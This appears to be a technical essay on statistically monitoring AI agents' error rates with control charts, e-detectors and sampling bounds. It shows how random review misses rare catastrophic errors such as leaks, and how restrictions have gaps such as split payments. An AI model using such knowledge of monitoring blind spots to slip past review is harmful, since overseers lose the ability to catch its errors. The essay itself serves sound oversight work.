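Walter Shewhart, the statistician who introduced control charts, distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes produce the ordinary chance variation of a stable process. With a steady 1% error rate, 500 reviews a day will find between one and nine errors on 96% of days. Special causes are identifiable changes, such as an edited prompt. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate AI agents, lists three that recur in the literature: drift in an agent's memory and retrieved context, new versions of its tools, and shifts in its environment or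 workload.

A control chart's limits are meant to keep engineers from treating a nine-error day as a special cause, which may lead them to "repair" an agent that was working normally.

Shewhart's chart for yes-or-no verdicts is the p-chart. It plots the share of errors in each sample and draws limits at

p₀ ± 3 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the baseline error rate. With p₀ at 1% and 500 reviews a day, the upper limit is 2.33%, so the chart signals on any day with 12 or more errors. The lower limit falls below zero, so the chart can't signal an improvement.

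If daily error counts were normally distributed, a three-sigma upper limit would produce a false alarm about once every two years. Counts of rare errors are skewed upwards, so false alarms actually occur about every 190 days. This is the chart's average run length, the average time until an alarm, when the error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the average run length drops to 3.3 days.

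The p-chart works poorly when most samples contain no errors. Suppose the company splits its 500 reviews among ten processes, and one of them has an error rate of 0.1%. About 95% of its daily samples of 50 contain no errors. The upper limit is 1.4%, and one error in 50 is 2%, so the chart signals at every error, roughly once every three weeks, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

### The CUSUM chart, one review at a time

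The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by updating after every review. The user chooses a baseline rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that the chart should detect quickly. The version for yes-or-no verdicts, the Bernoulli CUSUM, works as follows:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Score each review as in Wald's sequential test, adding ln(p₁/p₀) for an error and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct action.
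3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Signal when the score reaches a threshold h.

The score measures, in nats (natural-log units), how much better p₁ explains the recent reviews than p₀ does. When the chart is set to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, each error adds 0.693 and each correct action subtracts 0.0102, so about 68 correct actions cancel one error. At a 1% error rate, these changes average −0.0031 per review and the score stays near zero. At 2%, they average +0.0039 and the score climbs.

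The reset turns Wald's test into a monitor. Without it, 30 good days at a 1% error rate would lower the score to about −47. If the error rate then doubled, the score would take 24 days to get back to zero. In *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall describes this build-up of "credit" as a weakness of methods that hospitals have used to track deaths.

The reset also helps engineers diagnose a change. The last time the score was zero before a signal is an estimate of when the change began, and engineers can compare that time with the log of prompt edits and tool updates.

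### Running averages and gaps between errors

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart keeps a running estimate of the error rate. Each day it computes

new average = λ · today's error share + (1 − λ) · old average,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Its limits are narrower than the p-chart's by a factor of √(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ at 0.1 and 500 reviews a day, the upper limit is 1.31%. If the true rate jumps to 2%, the average typically crosses that limit on the fourth day. If it rises to only 1.2%, the average settles below the limit and the chart has to wait for a run of bad luck. The plotted value is at least an error rate, which managers can read more easily than a CUSUM score.

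A geometric chart plots the number of reviews from one error to the next, and short gaps suggest a higher error rate. The simplest version signals after a single short gap, so it ignores the evidence in earlier gaps. Even the strictest such rule, which signals only when two consecutive reviews are errors, gives a false alarm every 10,100 reviews on average when the error rate is 1%, and takes an average of 2,550 reviews to signal when the rate is 2%.

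A geometric CUSUM solves this by adding up the gaps between errors. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* (Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues) shows that, with matching settings, it signals at exactly the same moments as the Bernoulli CUSUM. Earlier researchers had called the geometric version superior because they compared a geometric chart that started partway to the threshold, as is usual, with a Bernoulli chart that started from zero. The geometric version needs updating only when an error turns up, which used to save clerks a lot of work, but a program that logs every verdict can use either.

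### Comparing charts by average run length

The table compares how quickly each chart signals after the error rate changes, assuming 500 reviews a day and a baseline error rate of 1%. To make the comparison fair, all the charts have the same average run length when the rate has not changed. The CUSUM has a threshold of 5.5 and is designed to detect a rise to 2%. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation that reproduces a published exact value to within 1%.

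| True error rate | p-chart, average days to signal | CUSUM, average days to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 190 | 190 |
| 1.2% | 51 | 35 |
| 1.5% | 13 | 7.5 |
| 2% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 |

The CUSUM saves the most days over the p-chart when the rise in the error rate is small. It is also faster at 10%, because it signals after about 90 reviews, while the p-chart can signal only at the end of the day.

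The CUSUM also detects drift faster than the switching rule for moving to tightened inspection. That rule gives a false alarm about every 1,400 days, and a CUSUM needs a threshold of 7.5 to match that rate. At a 2% error rate, the CUSUM signals after 3.4 days, compared with 5 for the switching rule. At 1.5%, it signals after 13 days, compared with 23.

Saccucci and colleagues calculated exact run lengths for a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. They also examined a head start, where the score begins halfway to the threshold instead of at zero.

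| True error rate | Average reviews to signal, starting at zero | With a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,249 | 27,880 |
| 1.5% | 2,847 | 2,327 |
| 2% | 952 | 664 |
| 2.5% | 527 | 335 |
| 5% | 158 | 90 |
| 10% | 66 | 36 |

The head start raises false alarms by about 5% and cuts the delay in detecting a 2% error rate by 30%. It has an effect only at the start, because the score soon returns to zero if the process is healthy. This suits agents restarting after a repair, when there is a real chance the repair didn't work. According to Saccucci and colleagues, the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs with head starts every day.

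Detection speed is misleading on its own. By their figures, a rule that signals when two errors fall within 25 reviews takes only 180 reviews to detect a 2% error rate. But at a 1% error rate it gives a false alarm every 567 reviews, nearly one a day for this company.

*A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (Sego, Woodall and Reynolds, 2008) compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method, which epidemiologists developed to monitor birth defects and which signals when several consecutive gaps between cases are short. The CUSUM did better in all but a very few cases. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA matters less. *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010) gives results for five established charts, including a CUSUM and an optimally tuned EWMA, on normally distributed measurements with one false alarm per 435 observations. All five took between 295 and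 324 observations to detect a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single yes-or-no review, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% is about that size.

### How long a rise from 1% to 2% takes to detect

The delay depends on the evidence that each review supplies once the rate has changed. On average, this is

p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a rise from 1% to 2%, it comes to 0.0139 − 0.0099, or about 0.0039 nats.

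For the threshold, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove a simple guarantee. If the chart signals when its score reaches ln A, it will run for at least A reviews on average before a false alarm. Suppose the company will tolerate one false alarm per 100,000 reviews, or 200 days. Then ln A is 11.5, and the score needs about 11.5/0.0039 ≈ 2,900 reviews to reach it, which takes six days at 500 a day. In general,

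delay in days ≈ ln A / (reviews per day × evidence per review).

Doubling the number of reviews halves the detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold, which lengthens the delay by a little over a day in this example.

The guarantee is a lower bound, and Shin and colleagues warn that for a CUSUM it can be "very conservative". With the threshold of 11.5 used here, the real average run length at a steady 1% error rate is about 40 million reviews, or more than 200 years. A company that trusts its baseline and is satisfied that errors are independent can use a threshold of 5.5 instead and detect the doubling in about 1,200 reviews, or two and a half days. Detection takes six days with the higher threshold, but its guarantee needs weaker assumptions.

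The same calculation for a rise from 1% to 1.2% gives 0.00019 nats per review. The evidence per review shrinks roughly with the square of the rise, so a rise one-fifth as large gives about one-twentieth as much. At a threshold of 11.5, the chart takes about 61,000 reviews, or four months, to detect the rise. Each tuned chart in the table below has a threshold that gives an actual average run length of 100,000 reviews.

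| Rise from 1% to | Evidence per review (nats) | Days at threshold 11.5 | Days with a tuned chart | Extra errors before the tuned chart signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.00019 | 121 | 22 | 4,500 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 21 | 6.6 | 3,300 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| 3% | 0.013 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1,800 |

The last column counts errors beyond the 1,000 a day the agents were already making. The smallest rise causes the most extra errors before anyone notices, because the delay grows faster than the number of extra errors per day shrinks. A company that wants to catch a rise to 1.2% within a week needs either several times as many reviews or more evidence from each one, which automated scores can sometimes provide.

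With a threshold of 11.5, reviewers must find about 60 errors before the chart detects a doubling of any low error rate. They find that many in six days when the error rate is 2%, but at the same pace, detecting a rise from one error in 100,000 actions to two would take 16 years, so errors this rare are too infrequent to chart.

Pooling several processes also dilutes the evidence of drift in any one of them. Suppose one of ten equal processes doubles its error rate from 1% to 2%. The pooled rate rises only to 1.1%, and a chart tuned for that rise needs about 48 days to detect it. Ten separate charts, each with 50 reviews a day, detect the change in about 24 days with no more false alarms in total. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found a starker difference when monitoring the quality of AI-written answers. At each of three sampling rates, a pooled detector always missed a mild decline confined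 to one topic, while separate detectors for each topic could detect it.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 95% confidence interval that a dashboard often shows around the current error rate is designed for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If a team checks repeatedly and raises an alarm whenever the interval excludes the baseline, its overall risk of a false alarm exceeds 5%. Testing each day's sample separately at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Checking a running total after every review raises the risk more slowly, because successive totals overlap, but the chance of an eventual false alarm still approaches 100%.

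Li measured the effect on an AI model that grades other models' answers. The grader regularly re-scored items from a fixed set of 200 human-labeled answers, and several detectors tracked the gap between its scores and the labels. In streams where nothing changed, a standard test on a rolling window, rerun at every observation, gave a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for an anytime-valid test.

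Anytime-valid tests stay reliable no matter how often someone checks them or when they decide to stop. The main tool is the e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll. To test the hypothesis that the error rate is at most 1%, the gambler starts with $1, which doubles with each error and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 with each correct action. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 · 2 + 0.99 · (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair, and if the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so a bankroll of $20 is evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level, however many times anyone has checked it.

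The logarithm of this bankroll is the CUSUM score without the reset, so it has the same problem with credit. After a good month, almost nothing is left to bet with. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every review and adding up all the bankrolls, in what they call an e-detector. For the running example, the total M follows a one-line rule:

new M = multiplier · (old M + 1).

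The chart signals when M reaches A. With A at 100,000, the average run length at a steady 1% error rate is between 100,000 and about 200,000 reviews. A rise to 2% takes about three days to detect, half the delay of the CUSUM with the same guarantee. The proof allows errors to be dependent, provided the chance of an error, given everything reviewed so far, never exceeds 1%. Clusters of errors can break that condition.

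An e-detector will also give a false alarm eventually. The company can cap the chance of ever having a false alarm, but then later changes take longer to detect. For agents that run for years, accepting occasional false alarms seems better.

An average run length does not show when those alarms come. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a guarantee on the mean alone "permits front-loaded false alarms". A chart could signal at once half the time and after 400 days otherwise, and still average 200 days. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for detectors of the summed kind, the chance of a false alarm within the first m reviews is at most m/A. For this company, that chance is at most 15% in the first 30 days.

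The practical gain over a well-tuned CUSUM is modest for plain error counts and larger when reviewers give graded scores, where the classical formulas need a model of how the scores vary. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, e-detectors gave the first provable control of average run length in many such problems. In Li's comparison, a relative of the CUSUM with a carefully calibrated threshold kept false alarms to 8% but detected a subtle change in the grader in only 8% of runs, against 97% for the e-process. On a second dataset the gap was narrower, at 40% against 83%, and different tuning might have narrowed it further.

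### Setting the baseline

All these charts measure change from p₀, so an error in p₀ affects all later monitoring. Woodall distinguishes Phase I, in which analysts check that past data are stable and estimate the baseline, from Phase II, in which they monitor new data against it.

Ten days of reviews give a rough baseline. If reviewers find 50 errors in 5,000 reviews, the estimate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%. If the true rate is 1.2%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5.5 will give a false alarm about every 35 days instead of every 190. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) shows the same effect in a monitor tested on programs playing the video game Seaquest. The monitor gave false alarms on 9% of unchanged episodes when its reference was 5 normal episodes, 6% when it was 10, and 3% when it was 20.

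A more dangerous mistake is to take the baseline from a period when the error rate was already too high. Suppose it was 2% during those ten days. The data look stable, so they pass the Phase I check, and a chart designed to detect a doubling is then set to detect a rise to 4%. It gives no signal while the agents make 2,000 errors a day. Before using a baseline, the company should compare it with an outside standard such as the AQL. At a 2% error rate, 5,000 reviews would find about 100 errors, which is easy to distinguish from the 50 implied by a 1% AQL.

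The company could instead set p₀ equal to the AQL and skip the estimate. The chart then detects agents that are worse than the company tolerates, but agents with a normal error rate of 0.3% could triple it without triggering a signal. Using two charts on the same reviews, one against the AQL and one against the agents' own record, covers both cases without extra reviews, though together they give more false alarms than one chart.

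A single baseline can also mislead when the mix of work changes. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with a 0.5% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 5.5% rate. The overall rate is 1%. If hard tasks grow to 30% of the work, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the agents are no worse at either kind of task. Hospitals face the same problem because their patients differ in age and condition. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM for them, in which each patient has a separate baseline probability. To detect a doubling of the odds of error, such a chart would subtract 0.005 for a correct easy action and 0.054 for a correct hard one. Customers would see twice as many errors after the shift towards hard tasks, but the chart would not respond to it, so the company should still track the raw rate.

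Some teams avoid choosing a baseline by continually recalculating it from recent data. If the error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, it doubles from 1% to 2% in 50 days. A baseline drawn from the previous 30 days also rises, so on day 50 the chart compares 2% with about 1.7%. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. Fixed limits kept signalling as the agents learned, while moving limits adjusted to the learning but also to slow deterioration. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

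For most companies, a fixed baseline that a person deliberately resets is safer than one that adjusts automatically, because with a fixed baseline someone has to decide that the new error rate is acceptable. A model update is an obvious time to reset it, since the old record describes a different agent. In one experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a question-answering system switched to a smaller model. Its miss rate stayed at 9.9% with fresh calibration data, just under the 10% target, but rose to 16.4% with the old model's scores.

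## Rare catastrophic errors: what sampling cannot find

With a cautious threshold, reviewers have to find about 60 errors before a control chart detects that an error rate has doubled. Waiting for that many is reasonable when the errors are misfiled notes, but not when a single error does severe, permanent damage, such as an agent wiping a production database or emailing the customer list to a stranger.

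### How many errors get past the reviewers first

Suppose reviewers choose actions at random, so every action has probability f of landing in the sample. Let E be the expected number of catastrophic errors up to and including the first one that reviewers see. At least one has to happen. With probability 1 − f it falls outside the sample, and the count continues as if from the beginning. So

E = 1 + (1 − f) · E, which gives E = 1/f.

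With 500 reviews for 100,000 daily actions, f is 0.5% and E is 200, so agents make an error 200 times on average by the time reviewers first see it. The error's rate doesn't appear in the formula and affects only how long this takes. An error with a rate of one in 100,000 happens about once a day, so reviewers first see it after 200 days on average. At one in a million, the average is five and a half years.

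If reviewers check a random fraction f of actions, the chance that they see at least one of the first k occurrences of an error is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When f is 0.5%, this chance passes 50% at the 139th occurrence and reaches 95% after about 600.

The same 500 daily reviews can detect a rise in a common error rate from 1% to 2% in about six days. Reviewers still miss 199 out of 200 of these errors, but the few they find are enough to show that the rate has changed. The company needs to catch every catastrophic error, however, and sampling misses the same share of those.

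Hiring twice as many reviewers only halves the average number of times an error occurs before one of them catches it. With 1,000 reviews a day, that average falls to 100, and an even chance of catching the first occurrence requires 50,000 reviews a day. Even then, a reviewer who reads the log afterwards finds the damage too late to prevent it.

The figure of 200 applies only to silent catastrophic errors, such as leaked data or a security setting that an agent has weakened. A wiped database doesn't need a reviewer to find it, because someone will notice within minutes.

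### What a clean record proves

If the true rate of an error is p, the probability of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Under this "rule of three", a reviewer who has seen n clean reviews and no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

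| Clean reviews | Time at 500 a day | Upper bound on the rate | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 day | 0.6% | 219,000 |
| 15,000 | 30 days | 0.02% | 7,300 |
| 182,500 | 1 year | 1 in 61,000 | 600 |
| 3 million | 16 years | 1 in a million | 37 |

If a year of sampling finds no catastrophic errors, the company still can't rule out 600 of them during that year. This is the same number as the 600 occurrences above because a clean sample puts an upper bound of about 3/f on the errors in the period it covers, however long that period is.

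The 16-year demonstration is also very easy to fail. Agents with a true error rate of exactly one in a million have only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million reviews without an error. To have a 95% chance, they would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. If reviewers find one error, the number of reviews required rises to about 4.7 million.

The rate of errors that would always be noticed is much easier to bound, because every action counts as a trial, whether or not anyone reviewed it. The agents take 3 million actions in 30 days. If none of those actions wrongly deleted a database, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of such deletions is below one in a million, provided the agents and their work stay the same.

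Automated grading removes the limit set by reviewers' time, but sampling is still likely to miss very rare errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release and having another model grade the answers. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

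*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour, which is the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean samples. When a known misbehaviour never appeared, the paper estimated its rate as 0.5 divided by one more than the number of samples. For 500 clean reviews, that formula gives 0.1%. The estimate is useful for comparing forecasts, but it depends only on the sample size.

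These gaps matter because of the volume of use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs were often rare for a supposedly safe model but would still occur at deployment scale.

### How much a prior belief can add

The rule of three doesn't account for what the company knew before the first review. A Bayesian analysis does, by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and updating it with the results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that a common kind of prior works like a record of earlier trials. In one version, the upper bound becomes 3/(n + b), where b is roughly the number of clean trials that the prior is worth. For 500 reviews to support a claim that the error rate is at most one in a million, b has to be almost 3 million,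 so somebody would have to justify treating the agents as if they had already passed that many trials.

Their main example is a new contrast dye for X-rays. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk below 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old dye's rate, the bound drops to 0.11%. Both bounds use the same patient data, so the sixteenfold difference comes from the belief that the new dye probably resembles the old one.

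An analyst who wants a prior meant to express ignorance still has to choose among several in common use. For 500 clean reviews, two of the standard ones give bounds of 0.6% and 0.38%.

Winkler and colleagues argue for using the best available information rather than leaning towards caution, because a cautious figure can mislead when used in another calculation. A newborn tested positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated chance that the baby had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. An engineer who relied on the upper bound could likewise be too quick to dismiss the first alarm in months from an automated monitor, a program that scores every action.

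For safety claims, I would still want the assumptions to lean the other way. Engineers who assess autonomous vehicles have a method for this.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

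Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any reviews, that the rate of a catastrophic error is at most g = one in ten million. The goal is 95% confidence that it is at most b = one in a million. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above b. After n clean reviews, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

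| Confidence before any reviews | Clean reviews needed for 95% | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 18 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 9.5 years |
| 90% | 830,000 | 4.5 years |
| 94% | 214,000 | 14 months |
| 95% | none | none |

A year of clean reviews raises 90% confidence to only 91.4%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence can reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. But almost all of the final confidence then comes from the prior, so the company needs good evidence for the prior.

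Experience with an earlier version is one possible source of evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods that count safe operation before a change as evidence for the new system, assuming the change was an improvement. But a model update can improve an agent overall and still make a particular rare error more likely. The paper also cites a more modest approach, in which staged deployment limits early risk and each stage requires evidence only that the system is likely to run without failure for a limited period ahead.

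*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, confidence in the system's reliability eventually falls as clean results accumulate. This happens because a very long clean run could also come from a system whose successes tend to occur in long runs. A few isolated failures can let confidence grow, because they are evidence against that kind of correlation.

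### How the standards treat critical defects

The inspection standards don't rely on sampling for their most dangerous defects. The Department of Defense limits the plans in MIL-STD-105E to AQLs of 0.01% or higher and calls them unsuitable where defect rates in parts per million are achievable. The 1963 edition let the department require suppliers to inspect every unit for critical defects, which it defined as those likely to endanger people or disable a major item such as a ship or aircraft. The department could also reject a batch as soon as one critical defect was found. ISO's 2026 edition still has a special clause for critical classes.

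The stated purpose of MIL-STD-1916, the Department of Defense's *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), is to move from detecting defects with AQLs to preventing them. The standard requires automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing operation for each critical characteristic, and it uses sampling only to check that the screening works.

Even that check needs a large sample. *A Study on the Attributes Sampling Plans in MIL-STD-1916* (Li, Al-Refaie and Tsao, 2011) gives the sample sizes for the level that the standard uses for critical characteristics. To pass, a batch of more than 30,720 items must have no defects in a sample of 3,072. That is six times the company's current number of reviews, and a day with one catastrophic error among 100,000 actions would still pass 97% of the time.

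The ammunition specification *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)* shows how to support a claim that fewer than one in a million items has an undetected critical defect, without inspecting millions of items. The contractor controls how often production creates a critical defect and how often the inspection equipment misses one, and the product of these rates must be below one in a million. For example, production might create a defect in fewer than 1 in 2,000 parts, and the equipment might miss fewer than 1 in 500 of those defects. By the rule of three, reviewing 6,000 parts and finding no critical defects would support the production rate, and planting 1,500 defective parts and catching all of them would support the equipment rate.

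The specification's own test of the equipment is weaker. It requires only 350 defective parts in this example (0.7 divided by the allowed miss rate), and equipment that misses exactly 1 in 500 would pass about half the time. The multiplication also assumes that the equipment catches real defects as reliably as planted ones. This assumption is more plausible for ammunition than for an AI agent, whose errors may look nothing like the ones an engineer thought to plant.

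### Preventing the error or reviewing every risky action

Making an error impossible, when the company can, is better than any sampling plan. An agent without permission to delete the production database can't wipe it that way. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, a mistaken deletion isn't catastrophic as long as someone notices within that time.

Such restrictions cover only the dangers somebody foresaw, and they often have gaps. A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't stop an agent from making 500 payments of $9,900. Restrictions also prevent useful work, such as repairing production systems that the agent isn't allowed to touch.

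The company can review in advance every dangerous action that the agents do need to take. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 daily actions are obviously risky, such as large payments, production deletions and changes to access rights. Reviewing them all takes 100 of the 500 daily reviews. If these actions include 90% of catastrophic errors and reviewers recognise them, the company stops 90% of catastrophic errors before they do any harm. Randomly sampling 500 completed actions would find 0.5% of them, after any harm had been done.

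The rest of the stream loses little coverage. It now gets 400 reviews, so its sampling fraction falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, and the average number of catastrophic errors before reviewers see one rises from 200 to 250.

The list of risky actions is the weak point, because a program has to recognise those actions before they run, and an email with the wrong attachment looks like any other email. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. Each call may look harmless on its own, so reviewers would have to see the agent's whole trajectory, the full sequence of actions it took on the task, to catch the error.

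### Counting precursors and near misses

A company can also watch for a more frequent event that comes before the catastrophe. If every catastrophe has to pass through the precursor, then

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) · P(catastrophe, given the precursor).

Suppose agents try to delete records without authorisation in 0.1% of actions, and a permission check stops all but one in 1,000 of these attempts. Unauthorised deletions then occur in one in a million actions. At 500 reviews a day, reviewers would need about 164 years to detect a doubling in the rate of deletions, but about 60 days to detect a doubling in the rate of attempts. If the permission check logs every attempt it blocks, a program can count them across all 100,000 actions and detect the change within a day.

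Researchers use the same multiplication to estimate rare failures before release. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied extremely long and repetitive answers. They found the prompts that produced the longest answers, searched near those for prompts that produced still longer ones, and repeated this until they reached the target length. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance, the overall probability is one in a million, but each step takes only a few trials to estimate. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits this problem because every extremely long answer is also a long answer, so the precursor is always present. The probabilities apply to the artificial prompts the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

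Many catastrophes have no such scale leading up to them. Yang and colleagues tested a rival method that makes small changes to a model's output, guided by a score. It produced no hits for events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Their own method alters the model's weights to make the event common, then adjusts each hit's contribution to the estimate according to how likely it was under the original model. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2, a small model, 95% of the method's estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

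*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also measures a failure where it is common and infers its rate where it is rare. In one example, this took 4,096 runs, while direct measurement would have taken about 87 times as many. These methods could give a company a better prior than guesswork, but the engineers have to name the failure before they can measure it.

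Near misses are least reliable as a guide to catastrophes when the two have different causes. Suppose agents misread account numbers, and a check against the invoice blocks 100 wrong payments a day, which are the near misses. The catastrophe is a very large payment to the wrong account, which happens once in a million actions. Some of these payments start with a misreading that the check fails to catch, but others start with a forged invoice, and the check doesn't block those because the account numbers match.

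The table shows what happens if engineers halve the misreadings, or if criminals send three times as many forged invoices.

| Share of catastrophes that begin with a misreading | Catastrophes a year now | After halving misreadings | After forgeries triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 | 18 | 37 |
| 50% | 37 | 27 | 73 |
| 10% | 37 | 35 | 102 |

Halving the misreadings cuts near misses from 100 a day to 50 in every row, which looks like a great improvement even where catastrophes barely decrease. When forgeries triple, near misses stay at 100 a day in every row, so a control chart of near misses gives no signal.

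To learn which row it is in, the company has to trace catastrophes back to their causes rather than count near misses. The cases can come from its own incidents, other companies' incidents or attacks staged by its own testers. Even if ten representative cases all began with a misreading, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of catastrophes begin some other way.

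## When errors come in clusters and agents change

The formulas behind sampling plans and control charts assume that errors are independent and the process is stable. The Department of Defense built its sampling tables for batches "produced in a stable environment". Agents regularly violate both assumptions. One misread instruction can cause errors in every later step of a task, thousands of copies of one model can share a fault, and an update can change the whole process at once.

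### How errors cluster

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined the trajectories of agents that wrote software or operated computers. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the increase probably reflects hard tasks, where every step is more likely to fail, but the errors cluster whatever the cause.

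Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same things. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model answer the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so together they gave about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and using forty copies didn't help. The correlation between different models' errors was lower, at 0.40. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), even programs written by different coding agents in different languages often failed together.

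In these experiments, every copy worked on the same problem, but a company's agents mostly work on different tasks. Those agents will make the same error when many of their tasks contain the same trigger, such as an invoice format that the model misreads.

### What clustering does to a sample

Let r be the correlation between errors in two actions from the same trajectory. If one reviewed action is an error, the chance that another from that trajectory is also an error is p + r(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate. With p at 1% and r at 0.3, this is about 31%.

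Suppose reviewers check m actions in each trajectory. The variance of their error count has a part from the single actions, m · p(1 − p), and a part from the pairs, m(m − 1) · r · p(1 − p). Dividing the total by the variance for independent actions gives the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys that interview several people in one neighbourhood.

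If the company's 500 daily reviews cover 10 actions from each of 50 trajectories, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7. The 500 reviews provide as much information as 500/3.7, or about 135, independent ones. Reading more of each trajectory barely helps, because one trajectory can never provide more information than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent reviews, which limits all 50 to about 167.

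The table shows the effect on the company's rules. The last column uses a beta-binomial model, in which each trajectory has its own error rate.

| | 500 independent reviews | 10 actions from each of 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that (500, 10) accepts a day with 1% errors | 99% | 89% |
| Chance that it accepts a day with 3% errors | 12% | 30% |
| p-chart false alarms at a steady 1% | every 190 days | every 12 days |
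| Chance of finding no errors at a 1% rate | 0.7% | 11% |

Clustering makes both kinds of mistake more common and a clean sample much weaker evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting the reduced sample size into the usual formulas gives only a rough answer. Using 135 in place of 500 gives a 26% chance of a clean sample, while the fuller model gives 11%. The design effect is good for a quick check, but a company that relies on clean samples should use the fuller model.

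### How to spread the reviews

Drawing actions at random from the whole day avoids most of this problem. If trajectories average 25 actions, the company's 100,000 actions come from about 4,000 trajectories. Among 500 randomly chosen actions, only about 30 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs share a trajectory, and the design effect is about 1.04. The curve for (500, 10) therefore stays accurate for that day's batch however its errors cluster. Clustering becomes a problem when reviewers save time by checking several actions in each log they open.

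Some of that saving is worth having. If understanding a trajectory takes c minutes and judging each action takes another a minutes, the most informative number of actions per trajectory is

m = √((c/a) · (1 − r)/r).

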